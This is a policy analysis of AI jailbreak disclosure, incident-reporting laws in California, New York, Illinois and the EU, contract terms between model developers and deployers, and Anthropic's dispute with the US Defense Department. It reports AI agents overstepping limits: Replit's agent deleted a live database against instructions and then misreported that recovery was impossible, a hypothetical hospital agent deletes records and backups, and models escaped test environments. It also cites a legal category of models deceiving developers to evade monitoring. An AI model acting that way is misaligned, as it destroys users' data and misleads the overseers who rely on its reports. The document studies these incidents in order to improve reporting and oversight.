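Software companies and the researchers who find flaws in their products mostly agree on what each should do. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and agrees not to publicize it for a limited period, often a few months. The maker repairs the flaw, and then the finder can publish. If several companies' products share the flaw, the finder can go to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated repairs between companies since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI needs the same system but has few of its parts.

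Many AI developers have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Amazon can reach Anthropic more easily than an independent researcher can, but Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several developers, reports that even established testers have no guarantee that developers will fix the flaws they find.

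Confidentiality is the next problem. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that can last indefinitely. A researcher whose technique works on both companies' models may not be free to warn the second company. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks is much less restrictive. It requires no such agreement, lets researchers warn other developers, and allows publication once the researcher and Anthropic agree on the timing. However, it pays nothing and covers only Fable 5.

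Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so disclosure programmes are the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The June repair partly supports them, since Anthropic trained its new filter in under three weeks, although the technique it had to block was narrow. Google is right that a jailbreak is harder to fix permanently than most software bugs, which programmers can often remove entirely. Anthropic's filter still misses a small share of attempts and blocks more legitimate work.

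Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report, warn all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give developers a limited time to make repairs before publication. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, but developers can choose whether to take part.

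Companies can also share information directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a March 2025 agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Amazon had joined the Forum in 2024, but it is unclear whether the company used this channel in June.

A clearing house would have helped in June mainly by giving Anthropic and the government the same evidence and an independent rating at the same time. Apart from incident reports required by law, there is no settled rule on when a distributor should tell the government about a flaw in another firm's model. Telling the government early makes sense if attackers are already using the technique or the developer ignores the warning. If the flaw is narrow and nobody has exploited it, the developer should normally get a short, fixed period to respond first.

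The clearing house would also need to warn distributors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that it notify the affected developers, but AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft may each have to install a new filter or suspend the model while they wait for one. If Google finds the next flaw in Claude and tells only Anthropic, a bank using the same model through AWS will depend on Anthropic to pass on the warning.

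## Who must report an incident, and who knows about it

Laws on AI incidents mostly require the developer to report them. But the firm that sells the product, or the customer that uses it, will often learn of an incident first, and no AI law now in force requires either to tell the developer. From December 2027, organisations that use a high-risk system in the EU will have to tell its provider about serious incidents, but the provider may not be the firm that trained the model.

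These laws mainly cover harm that has already happened. They would not normally cover a flaw that someone finds before it does damage, such as the one Amazon found in Fable 5.

### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The text that AGORA reproduces lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
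- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of the four categories can happen without anyone getting hurt or losing property. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law use the same categories.

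The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is much broader. It covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident that seriously injures one patient qualifies, even if no one lost control of the model.

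### Who reports, to whom and how fast

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

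| Law | Who reports | What counts | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident involving its own frontier model | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
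| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has; 24 hours for imminent danger | Not in force until January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developer | Same as California | State emergency management agency and Attorney General; for imminent danger, as in California | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Not in force until January 1, 2027 |
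| EU, Article 55 with the Code of Practice | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | In force; the deadlines in days apply to firms that signed the Code |
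| EU, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident involving the system | National authority where the incident happened | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | No practical effect until December 2, 2027 |
| EU, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident that it identifies | The system's provider first, then any importer or reseller and the national authority | Immediately | Not in force until December 2, 2027 |

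Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so lawmakers did not formally postpone it. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and until those rules apply, Article 73 has no systems to cover.

Reports under the EU's two duties can also go to different authorities. The AI Office receives incident reports about a system if the same company or group made both the system and its model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If the firms are unrelated, the system's provider normally reports to a national authority and the model's provider to the AI Office. Each authority could then receive only part of the information about an incident. The European Commission (2025) also separated the two duties in its draft guidance,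 which covers Article 73 but not Article 55. It has since published a template for reporting model incidents, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

A developer may struggle to fill in such a report. Under the Code, it must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. When the model ran inside another firm's product, that firm or its customer has most of this information. The Code allows a provider that lacks information at first to record that fact and report what it does know, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

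### An agent deletes a hospital's records

Suppose a software firm sells hospitals an agent that finds and merges duplicate patient records. The agent runs on a developer's frontier model, which the software firm accesses through a distributor. In March 2027, when all three state laws will be in force, the agent deletes 40,000 records at one hospital, along with the backups.

Staff find the records missing the next morning, on day 1. On day 2 a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies prescribes a drug that seriously injures the patient. On day 6 the software firm traces the deletion to commands its agent issued. The developer learns of the incident on day 20, when the software firm sends it a complaint about the model.

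| Firm | What it can see | When its clock starts under AI law | Must it tell the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The missing records and the injury, but perhaps not the cause | Never | No |
| Software firm | The agent's instructions and the commands it issued | Never | Only if a contract requires it |
| Distributor | Prompts and outputs, if it keeps them; nothing about the patient | Never | Only if a contract requires it |
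| Developer | Nothing, unless another firm shares it | Day 20 | Not applicable |

If the hospital is in New York, the developer has 72 hours from day 20 and must report by day 23. It may also have to report to California by day 35, because SB 53's reporting rule does not require the incident to happen in California.

Both duties depend on whether this was a "loss of control", a term neither statute defines. There would be a good case for applying it to an agent that deleted records after a clear instruction to keep them, but not to one that faithfully carried out a badly written instruction. The software firm could tell from its logs which had happened, but the developer may not have a right to see them. If the doctor had noticed the missing allergy record and nobody had been injured, the developer would not have to report the incident unless the damage exceeded $1 billion.

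If the hospital is in Belgium, the developer does not need to decide who had control. The injury is serious harm to health, so the Code gives the developer 15 days from learning of its model's involvement, until day 35. The report could be due on day 22 if the deletion also seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, which can include hospitals. Signatories must report such disruption within two days, even if they only reasonably suspect that the model caused it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A surviving backup would help the developer argue that the disruption was not irreversible.

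Articles 26 and 73 would not apply to this agent even in 2028, because merging duplicate records is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. They could apply to an agent that also ranked emergency patients by urgency. The hospital would then have to tell the software firm immediately. The software firm would have to report to the national authority by day 17 at the latest, since the 15-day deadline can run from when the hospital became aware of the injury. But neither article would require anyone to tell the developer.

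### The duty without the knowledge

Between day 6 and day 20, the software firm knows what its agent did but has no duty to report it. The developer, which does have that duty, does not know that anything has happened. The developer is not breaking the law, because its time limit for reporting has not started to run.

The 24-hour rule shows the harm from this delay most clearly. On day 2, other patients in the hospital are still in danger, and a developer that knew this would have to alert an authority within a day. By day 20, the warning is of little use. If the distributor deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days, as AWS does for the Fable models, the developer also has only ten days left to request that evidence.

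A developer that serves the model itself may not know about the incident either. Under a zero data retention agreement, it would have processed the agent's commands without keeping a copy. Even with a copy, it might see only a valid instruction to delete some files, with no sign that the files belonged to a hospital or that the backups were gone.

The laws do give developers some responsibility for finding out about incidents. A large developer's framework under SB 53 must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. Signatories to the EU Code must also watch news reports, research papers and incident databases. These measures work well for incidents that become public, but a hospital that has lost its patient records may prefer to keep quiet, and the software firm may fear losing its other customers.

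If the agent ran on a model below the 10^26 threshold, California would only encourage the developer to report. Illinois would do the same, according to its General Assembly's text.

### Two incidents that involved two firms

In July 2025, a coding agent sold by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. Replit had built the agent largely on Anthropic's Claude models. The database held records on more than a thousand executives, and the agent deleted it even though Lemkin had told it to make no changes. The agent also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data.

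Lemkin himself disclosed the incident on social media almost immediately. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days that the deletion was unacceptable. Replit began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Masad treated the incident as a failure of Replit's product and did not blame Claude. Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly.

Replit was right to start with its own product, because separate databases would have protected Lemkin no matter which model the agent used. But that fix does not explain why the model ignored an instruction, and other companies' agents ran on the same models. Anthropic would have needed Replit's logs to investigate the failure properly. The public record does not show whether Anthropic got them.

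The second incident involved Kumma, a teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and was sold by the Singaporean company FoloToy. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests in which the bear told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sex in explicit detail. Within days FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety audit, and OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. The bear was on sale again before the end of the month.

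OpenAI placed the responsibility on the toymaker FoloToy, which presented the problem as one for its own safety review. Because OpenAI controlled access to the model, it could cut off FoloToy, whereas a developer that had published its model's weights could only have criticised the company.

An outsider disclosed each incident, and the firm that sold the product then responded. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would not have required anyone to report either incident, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The two incidents are also a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because Lemkin has a large online following and PIRG publishes its tests, whereas a hospital's software supplier might settle a similar failure privately.

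### Uncertainty about developers' own incidents

Even when a developer's own agent causes an incident, it can be unclear whether the developer must report it. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU after its agent broke into Hugging Face. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required the report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

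One reason for doubt is that the Act's definition depends on harm. If a company catches an intruding agent quickly, the intrusion may cause no serious damage to property or health, even though it reveals a lot about the model. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches suggests a broader definition, but the Code is voluntary and cannot broaden the Act's.

A software firm following this dispute could reasonably be unsure whether anyone would care about a near miss in its own product. If the hospital agent had tried to delete the records and a permission setting had stopped it, the developer would probably want to know, but the three state laws would not require a report.

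### No official count yet

No official figure exists yet for reports received under these laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first summary by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. All three will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may not learn which incidents involved a second firm.

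A low incident count from California would be hard to interpret. Critical incidents may be rare, which is plausible given how much harm the definition requires, or developers may not have heard about them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms. Most of these would probably not appear in the summary, since they apparently injured no one.

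### Getting the information to the developer

The quickest remedy is a contract that requires distributors and customers to tell the developer about serious incidents, which needs no new law. But a developer has no such contract with most people who download open weights, and the contract does not give a regulator any right to the information.

A statutory duty on deploying firms would be more reliable, and the one American hospitals already have is a good model. If a medical device may have caused a death, the hospital must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration within ten working days. If it may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must tell the manufacturer, which then has its own duty to report. The hospital does not have to work out what went wrong inside the device.

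A similar rule for AI would have missed the hospital incident if it applied only to large distributors, because the distributor saw only prompts and outputs. The software firm had the commands and heard about the damage from the hospital. It would be reasonable to require any firm that sells an AI agent to notify the developer and an authority within a few days of learning of a death, serious injury or very large loss, if it has reason to think the model contributed.

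*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to set out the choices that such a rule involves. Lawmakers have to decide the system's purpose, who submits and receives reports, which types of incident count, and whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. They also have to decide how to enforce reporting, whether reporters can be anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The state laws make developers responsible for reporting and require almost no reports of near misses. This keeps the number of reports manageable but leaves out much of what deploying firms know.

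In November 2026, state officials recommended that California expand incident reporting and set baseline standards for all AI companies. The announcement does not specify whether the expanded reporting duty would cover firms that only deploy other firms' models. If it only covers more kinds of incident, the developer in the hospital example will still depend on the software firm's complaint to learn of the incident.

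### Public channels and shared databases

People outside the developer, such as the software firm or a nurse, can already report to California, and New York and Illinois will have to set up similar channels. State officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. The laws provide for officials to pass reports to other parts of government but do not mention passing them to the developer. A nurse could therefore report a problem to the state without the developer, which could repair the model, hearing about it.

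A shared database would also help trace failures to a model that several firms use. Suppose five software firms sell hospital agents built on the same model, and each sees one unexplained deletion. Each firm might blame its own code, but someone who could compare the five reports would suspect the model. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has worked on a common reporting framework, which the Commission has tried to follow in its draft guidance. Common categories would make such comparisons easier, provided the reports include the model's name and version.

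Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a debate over a US federal system for reporting AI incidents. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, favours a narrower system for critical incidents involving specific capabilities and warns that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. A representative of the Future Society, a think tank, replies that a well-designed system would reduce this risk, because a company that reported incidents and learned from them would have evidence that it acted reasonably.

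The reply is right about companies that repair what they report, but it is less convincing for a software firm whose report is the first evidence that its product injured someone. Lawmakers could reduce such a firm's fear of reporting by limiting the use of the report in court while leaving the underlying logs available to the injured patient.

### Double reporting and confidentiality

Companies can fairly object that one event may already require several reports. In the Belgian version of the hospital case, the hospital may have to report the lost records under data protection law, and the developer has to report to the AI Office. If the agent were high-risk, the software firm would also have to report to a national authority. A notice to the developer would add paperwork while engineers are trying to recover the data.

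The American laws offer a partial solution. Each lets a developer satisfy the state's incident rules by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, though New York also requires copies of the reports. Deploying firms could similarly be allowed to file one form that goes to every authority and the developer. Some duplication is still useful, because the software firm might report that the model ignored an instruction while the developer reports that the instruction was ambiguous, and an investigator should see both accounts.

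Confidentiality is a more serious objection for hospitals, law firms and banks. A full log of the agent's work at a hospital would contain patient records, which the software firm's contract may forbid it from sharing. But a first notice does not need those records. The model's version, a general description of the instruction, the command that caused the damage and the type of harm would usually be enough to start the developer's own reporting deadline and let it look for the same failure elsewhere.

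Attackers could use a detailed public report to repeat the failure. The three state laws therefore exempt incident reports from public records requests and keep sensitive details out of the published summaries. If deploying firms also had to report, their reports would need the same protection. Allowing anonymous reports would encourage more of them, especially about near misses, but an authority cannot ask for the logs if it does not know who sent the report. For deaths and serious injuries, the authority should therefore know the firm's name even if the public does not.

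The authority would also need enough staff to read the reports it receives. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the first decisions California has to make. A rule that required reports of every agent's minor errors would bury the hospital's report among thousands of others, so a new reporting duty should start with deaths, serious injuries and very large losses.

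## How contracts pass safety duties from one firm to another

No AI law now in force requires the software firm in the hospital example to tell the developer that its agent deleted patient records, but a contract could. However, the published terms mostly forbid certain uses and rarely require a customer to report harm. They also give the developer few ways to find out about it.

### How a term passes down the chain

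Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to follow the company's usage policy, its name for an acceptable use policy, when they use Claude. The terms incorporate the policy by reference, making it part of the contract without repeating its text, so a customer that breaks the policy also breaks the contract.

The same policy binds customers on Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the Claude models as "sold by Anthropic", even though they run on Amazon's servers. A bank that uses Claude there accepts Anthropic's licence directly, and the licence includes the usage policy.

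Amazon's own terms add a second obligation. In May 2026 they required customers to comply with each developer's use policies, which were "incorporated into these Service Terms by this reference", according to *Third-Party Model Provider Policy Incorporation by Reference* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Another ConductAtlas record has different wording, under which a customer agrees to the developer's terms by using the model. If the first wording is current, Amazon can treat a breach of Anthropic's policy as a breach of its own contract with the customer. AWS (2025) also applies its own Responsible AI Policy to third-party models and forbids uses such as intentional disinformation.

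Microsoft uses a different method for Grok, xAI's model. Microsoft sells access to Grok directly, so xAI would ordinarily have no contract with the customer to enforce. But Microsoft's terms for its Foundry service name xAI as "an intended third-party beneficiary with the right to enforce" xAI's acceptable use policy. A third-party beneficiary is someone outside a contract who can enforce it because the parties intended to give them that right. Meta and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, have the same right over their own terms. The terms for Mistral's models contain restrictions but don't give Mistral this right, so Mistral may have to ask Microsoft to enforce them.

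The chain of contracts can be longer. *Additional AI Terms* (2026), from the software firm Hyland, subjects Hyland's customers to Amazon's service terms and the model developers' terms by linking to both. If a hospital buys a Hyland product that uses Claude on Bedrock and a hospital employee breaks Anthropic's policy, Hyland could enforce the policy against the hospital, and Anthropic could suspend Hyland. It is less clear whether Anthropic could sue the hospital.

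Developers differ in how much they ask of the firm that deals with the final user. Anthropic says its customers' users must also comply. Cohere, another developer on Bedrock, treats a user's breach as the customer's own. Black Forest Labs asks the most, requiring its customers to sign an enforceable agreement with their users and to cut off any user they know to be breaking it.

### What each clause achieves

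| Clause | What it achieves | Who can invoke it | Do published terms contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Makes misuse a breach of contract | Developer with a contract or beneficiary right; often the distributor | Yes, almost everywhere |
| Ban on disabling safeguards | Allows action before any harm occurs | Distributor or developer | Yes, for Amazon, Mistral and Black Forest Labs |
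| Limits on fine-tuning | Requires permission to change the model | Developer | Yes, for Cohere and Black Forest Labs |
| Notice | Alerts the developer to a problem | Developer | Only for certain events, such as a compromised account |
| Audit and information | Lets the developer ask how a customer uses the model | Developer | Anthropic can ask questions, but has no general right to inspect |
| Suspension | Stops use without waiting for a court | Whoever controls access | Yes, for Anthropic and Amazon |
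| Indemnity | Moves the cost of an outsider's claim | The firm facing the claim | Yes, almost everywhere |

Amazon's terms forbid customers to disable or circumvent safety mechanisms, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Circumventing Safety and Content Restrictions*. Mistral's terms on Foundry go further and prohibit "performing any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". A customer that tested Mistral's safeguards in its own product could breach that clause. Although the ban is meant to protect safeguards, it can discourage customers from testing them for flaws.

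Black Forest Labs requires its customers either to filter for unlawful content or to review outputs before distributing them, and to take reasonable measures to monitor their users for abuse. Of the published terms discussed here, its terms most clearly pass an active safety duty to the deploying firm.

The limits on fine-tuning do less for safety. Cohere requires written approval for modifications, and Black Forest Labs permits only modifications that it authorises or that Microsoft's service allows. Neither company requires whoever modifies the model to check whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to train competing models mainly protects its business.

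In the hospital example, the software firm could have kept quiet for two weeks without breaching the notice clauses in Anthropic's or Cohere's standard terms. Anthropic's customers must report a compromised account or an attack on it, but the agent deleted the records through a valid account. Cohere requires immediate notice when a user breaches its terms, but an agent can injure a patient without any user breaching them.

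Anthropic's customers "must cooperate with reasonable requests for information" about their compliance with the usage policy. This duty helps once Anthropic suspects a violation, but for most models on Bedrock, Anthropic would first need a tip from Amazon or someone else. Cohere says it receives usage data from distributors, such as volume, but no customer content except for support. A sudden rise in volume might look suspicious but would not show what the customer was doing.

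The suspension clause is the most useful one in an emergency. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the policy, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses, but terminating a contract for a breach requires 30 days' notice. Anthropic's Bedrock terms also include the suspension clause, though Anthropic would presumably need Amazon's cooperation to use it there.

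### Who pays when an outsider sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover another firm's costs if a third party brings a claim against it. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that Claude or its outputs infringe intellectual property. In return, customers must defend Anthropic against claims related to their inputs or to uses that break the usage policy. The part about inputs could be very broad, since an agent's work normally begins with an input from the customer.

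These promises fall outside the general limit on liability, which is the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a software firm paid Anthropic $300,000 last year and broke the usage policy. If a person injured as a result won $4 million from Anthropic, the firm would owe Anthropic the full $4 million. If Claude malfunctioned instead and caused the firm $4 million in direct losses, the firm could recover at most $300,000, and nothing for lost profits or data. (Both results assume that a court or arbitrator upholds the clauses.)

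Other developers require broader indemnities from their customers. On Foundry, Meta's terms require the customer to cover any third-party claim related to its use of Llama, even if the customer has not breached the terms. Cohere's terms require the customer to cover claims from using Cohere's model in combination with the customer's own application, which describes most commercial products. These clauses give deploying firms a reason to be careful, but they reduce the developer's incentive to be careful. They also give the developer little protection if the deploying firm is a start-up that cannot pay.

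Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes an indemnity conditional on safeguards. Microsoft defends customers of its Azure OpenAI service against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims only if they have instructed the model not to infringe copyright, tested their product for copied material and kept the report. For open-ended text or code generation, they must also keep the filter against jailbreaks switched on. A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must prove that it took the required precautions.

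Microsoft's commitment covers only intellectual property, as does Anthropic's promise to its customers. Developers could extend the same approach to physical harm by offering to share the cost of injury claims with any customer that had kept its filters on, tested its agent and saved the logs. That would give deploying firms a financial reason to maintain safeguards, and would produce evidence about what went wrong.

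### Private deals

Large customers can negotiate different terms. Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, publishes an adapted version of Anthropic's terms that limits a federal agency's data protection duties to those under federal law but keeps the usage policy binding. Most negotiated agreements are not public, including the one that governs how Amazon hosts Claude.

A lawsuit revealed part of one such arrangement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the firms that supplied Claude to the Defense Department had agreed to a usage policy that was less restrictive than the commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's public policy therefore doesn't reliably show what its most powerful customers may do.

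### Claude in Palantir's Maven system

The military usage policy kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of partners such as Palantir, whose Maven system helps the military choose targets.

The court described the military policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model once it is deployed there. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

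A technical safeguard takes effect without anyone having to report a breach, whereas a usage policy depends on someone discovering the breach and telling Anthropic. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency.

On February 28, 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played (Stan 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He added that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*,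 September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26 (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026).

Amodei's two statements are compatible, since he could judge the general type of use without knowing what happened in one strike. But they show how little the clause covers. On Amodei's reading, a human decision is enough to keep a strike within the policy, even if the person has only seconds to check the target or relies on old intelligence. A stricter contract could require better checks and a report to Anthropic after civilian deaths. Even then, Anthropic would depend on Palantir or the department for the facts, many of which would be classified.

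### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by the department and its contractors. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

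On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. His department formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March. It also told its staff to write the ban into contracts with defence suppliers, so the customer at the end of the chain was setting the terms for everyone else in it.

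One of the department's reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use, but a senior official wrote that the question raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software.

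Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so asking Palantir was one of its few ways to learn how the military used Claude. A right to information is of little use if a powerful customer treats a question as a threat. But the department had some basis for its concern. According to the same official, Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its bans. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier's answer during an operation.

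Two courts have since reached different results. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the procurement statute's definition of a supply chain risk. It noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after designating it a danger. But it accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier.

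On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under a different, broader procurement law. The majority found that the Department of War had acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that any replacement supplier would face the same choice between the department's demands and a national security label. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to do so.

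If the appeals court's ruling stands, a developer that insists on a safety restriction could lose more than its own contract with the military, because contractors would also have to remove its model from the systems they supply. An ordinary customer that objects to a restriction, such as a bank, can only buy from another developer.

### Model clauses for public buyers

The "any lawful use" rule is a standard procurement clause, but it removes the developer's restrictions and leaves only legal ones. The contract therefore sets no limit on uses that the law doesn't address, and Anthropic argued that the law largely doesn't address AI surveillance.

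The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI let the buyer impose safety duties on the supplier. The full version, for high-risk systems, follows the AI Act's requirements, and a lighter version covers other systems. The clauses are voluntary. A city buying a recruitment tool could use them to require risk management, documentation and human oversight before the Act's own requirements take effect in December 2027.

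Such clauses bind only the supplier that signs them. If the supplier has built its tool on another firm's model, it needs matching promises from the model's developer, and a small software firm buying on standard terms is unlikely to get them. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, provide Claude "as is". The software firm would then owe the city assurances about the model that it had not received from the developer.

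### Licences for open weights

A developer that publishes its weights can still attach conditions to their use. Microsoft's terms for Llama forbid military, nuclear and espionage uses, and require a company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. They also bar companies based in the EU from using Llama's multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) through Microsoft's service.

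That last restriction does not apply to users of a customer's finished product, so an American company could still offer Europeans a product built on these models. Meta could therefore hardly rely on this clause alone to pass a provider's AI Act duties to that company.

Some licences restrict very little. Alibaba's Qwen3 models use Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that does not limit what people may do with the software. Amazon itself sells access to Qwen models through its Bedrock service and refers customers to each model's licence, but Amazon's own policy also forbids certain uses. A firm that runs Qwen on its own servers has no such contract with Amazon.

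Even a strict licence doesn't let the developer see how people use the model, so Meta could sue over a breach only if it learned of the breach some other way. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a large company but is unlikely to deter an anonymous attacker. A developer can get more control through a separate agreement, such as the commercial partnership that Moonshot says covered Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5, but the terms of such deals are rarely public.

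Llama's attribution clause requires customers to display "Built with Llama" on products that use the model, including those built on modified or distilled versions. If someone found a serious flaw in Llama, the label would help Meta or a regulator identify the firms to warn, although it does not show how people use a product.

### What contracts add, and where they fail

Unlike a safety framework, a contract can bind a software firm that has no framework of its own, and the firm can lose access to the model or have to pay if it breaks the terms. But outsiders rarely learn whether anyone enforces these terms. Anthropic's contracts send most disputes to binding arbitration, which is usually private. If Anthropic penalised a bank for removing a safeguard, other banks and regulators might never hear of it.

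Standard terms can also change quickly. Anthropic can amend its terms with 30 days' notice, which it can give by posting the new terms, although it also promises to email its customers. Hyland's customers may get no such email, because their contract is with Hyland. Hyland links to Amazon's pages instead of copying the terms, so a change to those pages could alter a hospital's obligations without anyone at the hospital noticing. ConductAtlas recorded changes to Amazon's service terms on July 30, August 18 and September 2, 2026. Microsoft allows more time under its copyright commitment, normally giving customers six months to adopt a new precaution for an existing service.

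Bargaining power also affects who bears the risk. The Defense Department could demand that Anthropic remove restrictions, and large banks helped design Anthropic's new monitoring system. A small software firm usually has to accept the standard terms, including the indemnity, even if the developer is better able to prevent the harm.

People harmed by an AI product have the weakest position. Microsoft's terms give xAI the right to enforce them, but don't give that right to a person injured by someone else's misuse of Grok. The firms could extend the right to injured people, but they have little reason to invite more claims against themselves. The patient in the hospital example is not a party to any of the contracts for the agent, so would have to rely on liability law.

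## Who is liable when no safety commitment settles the matter

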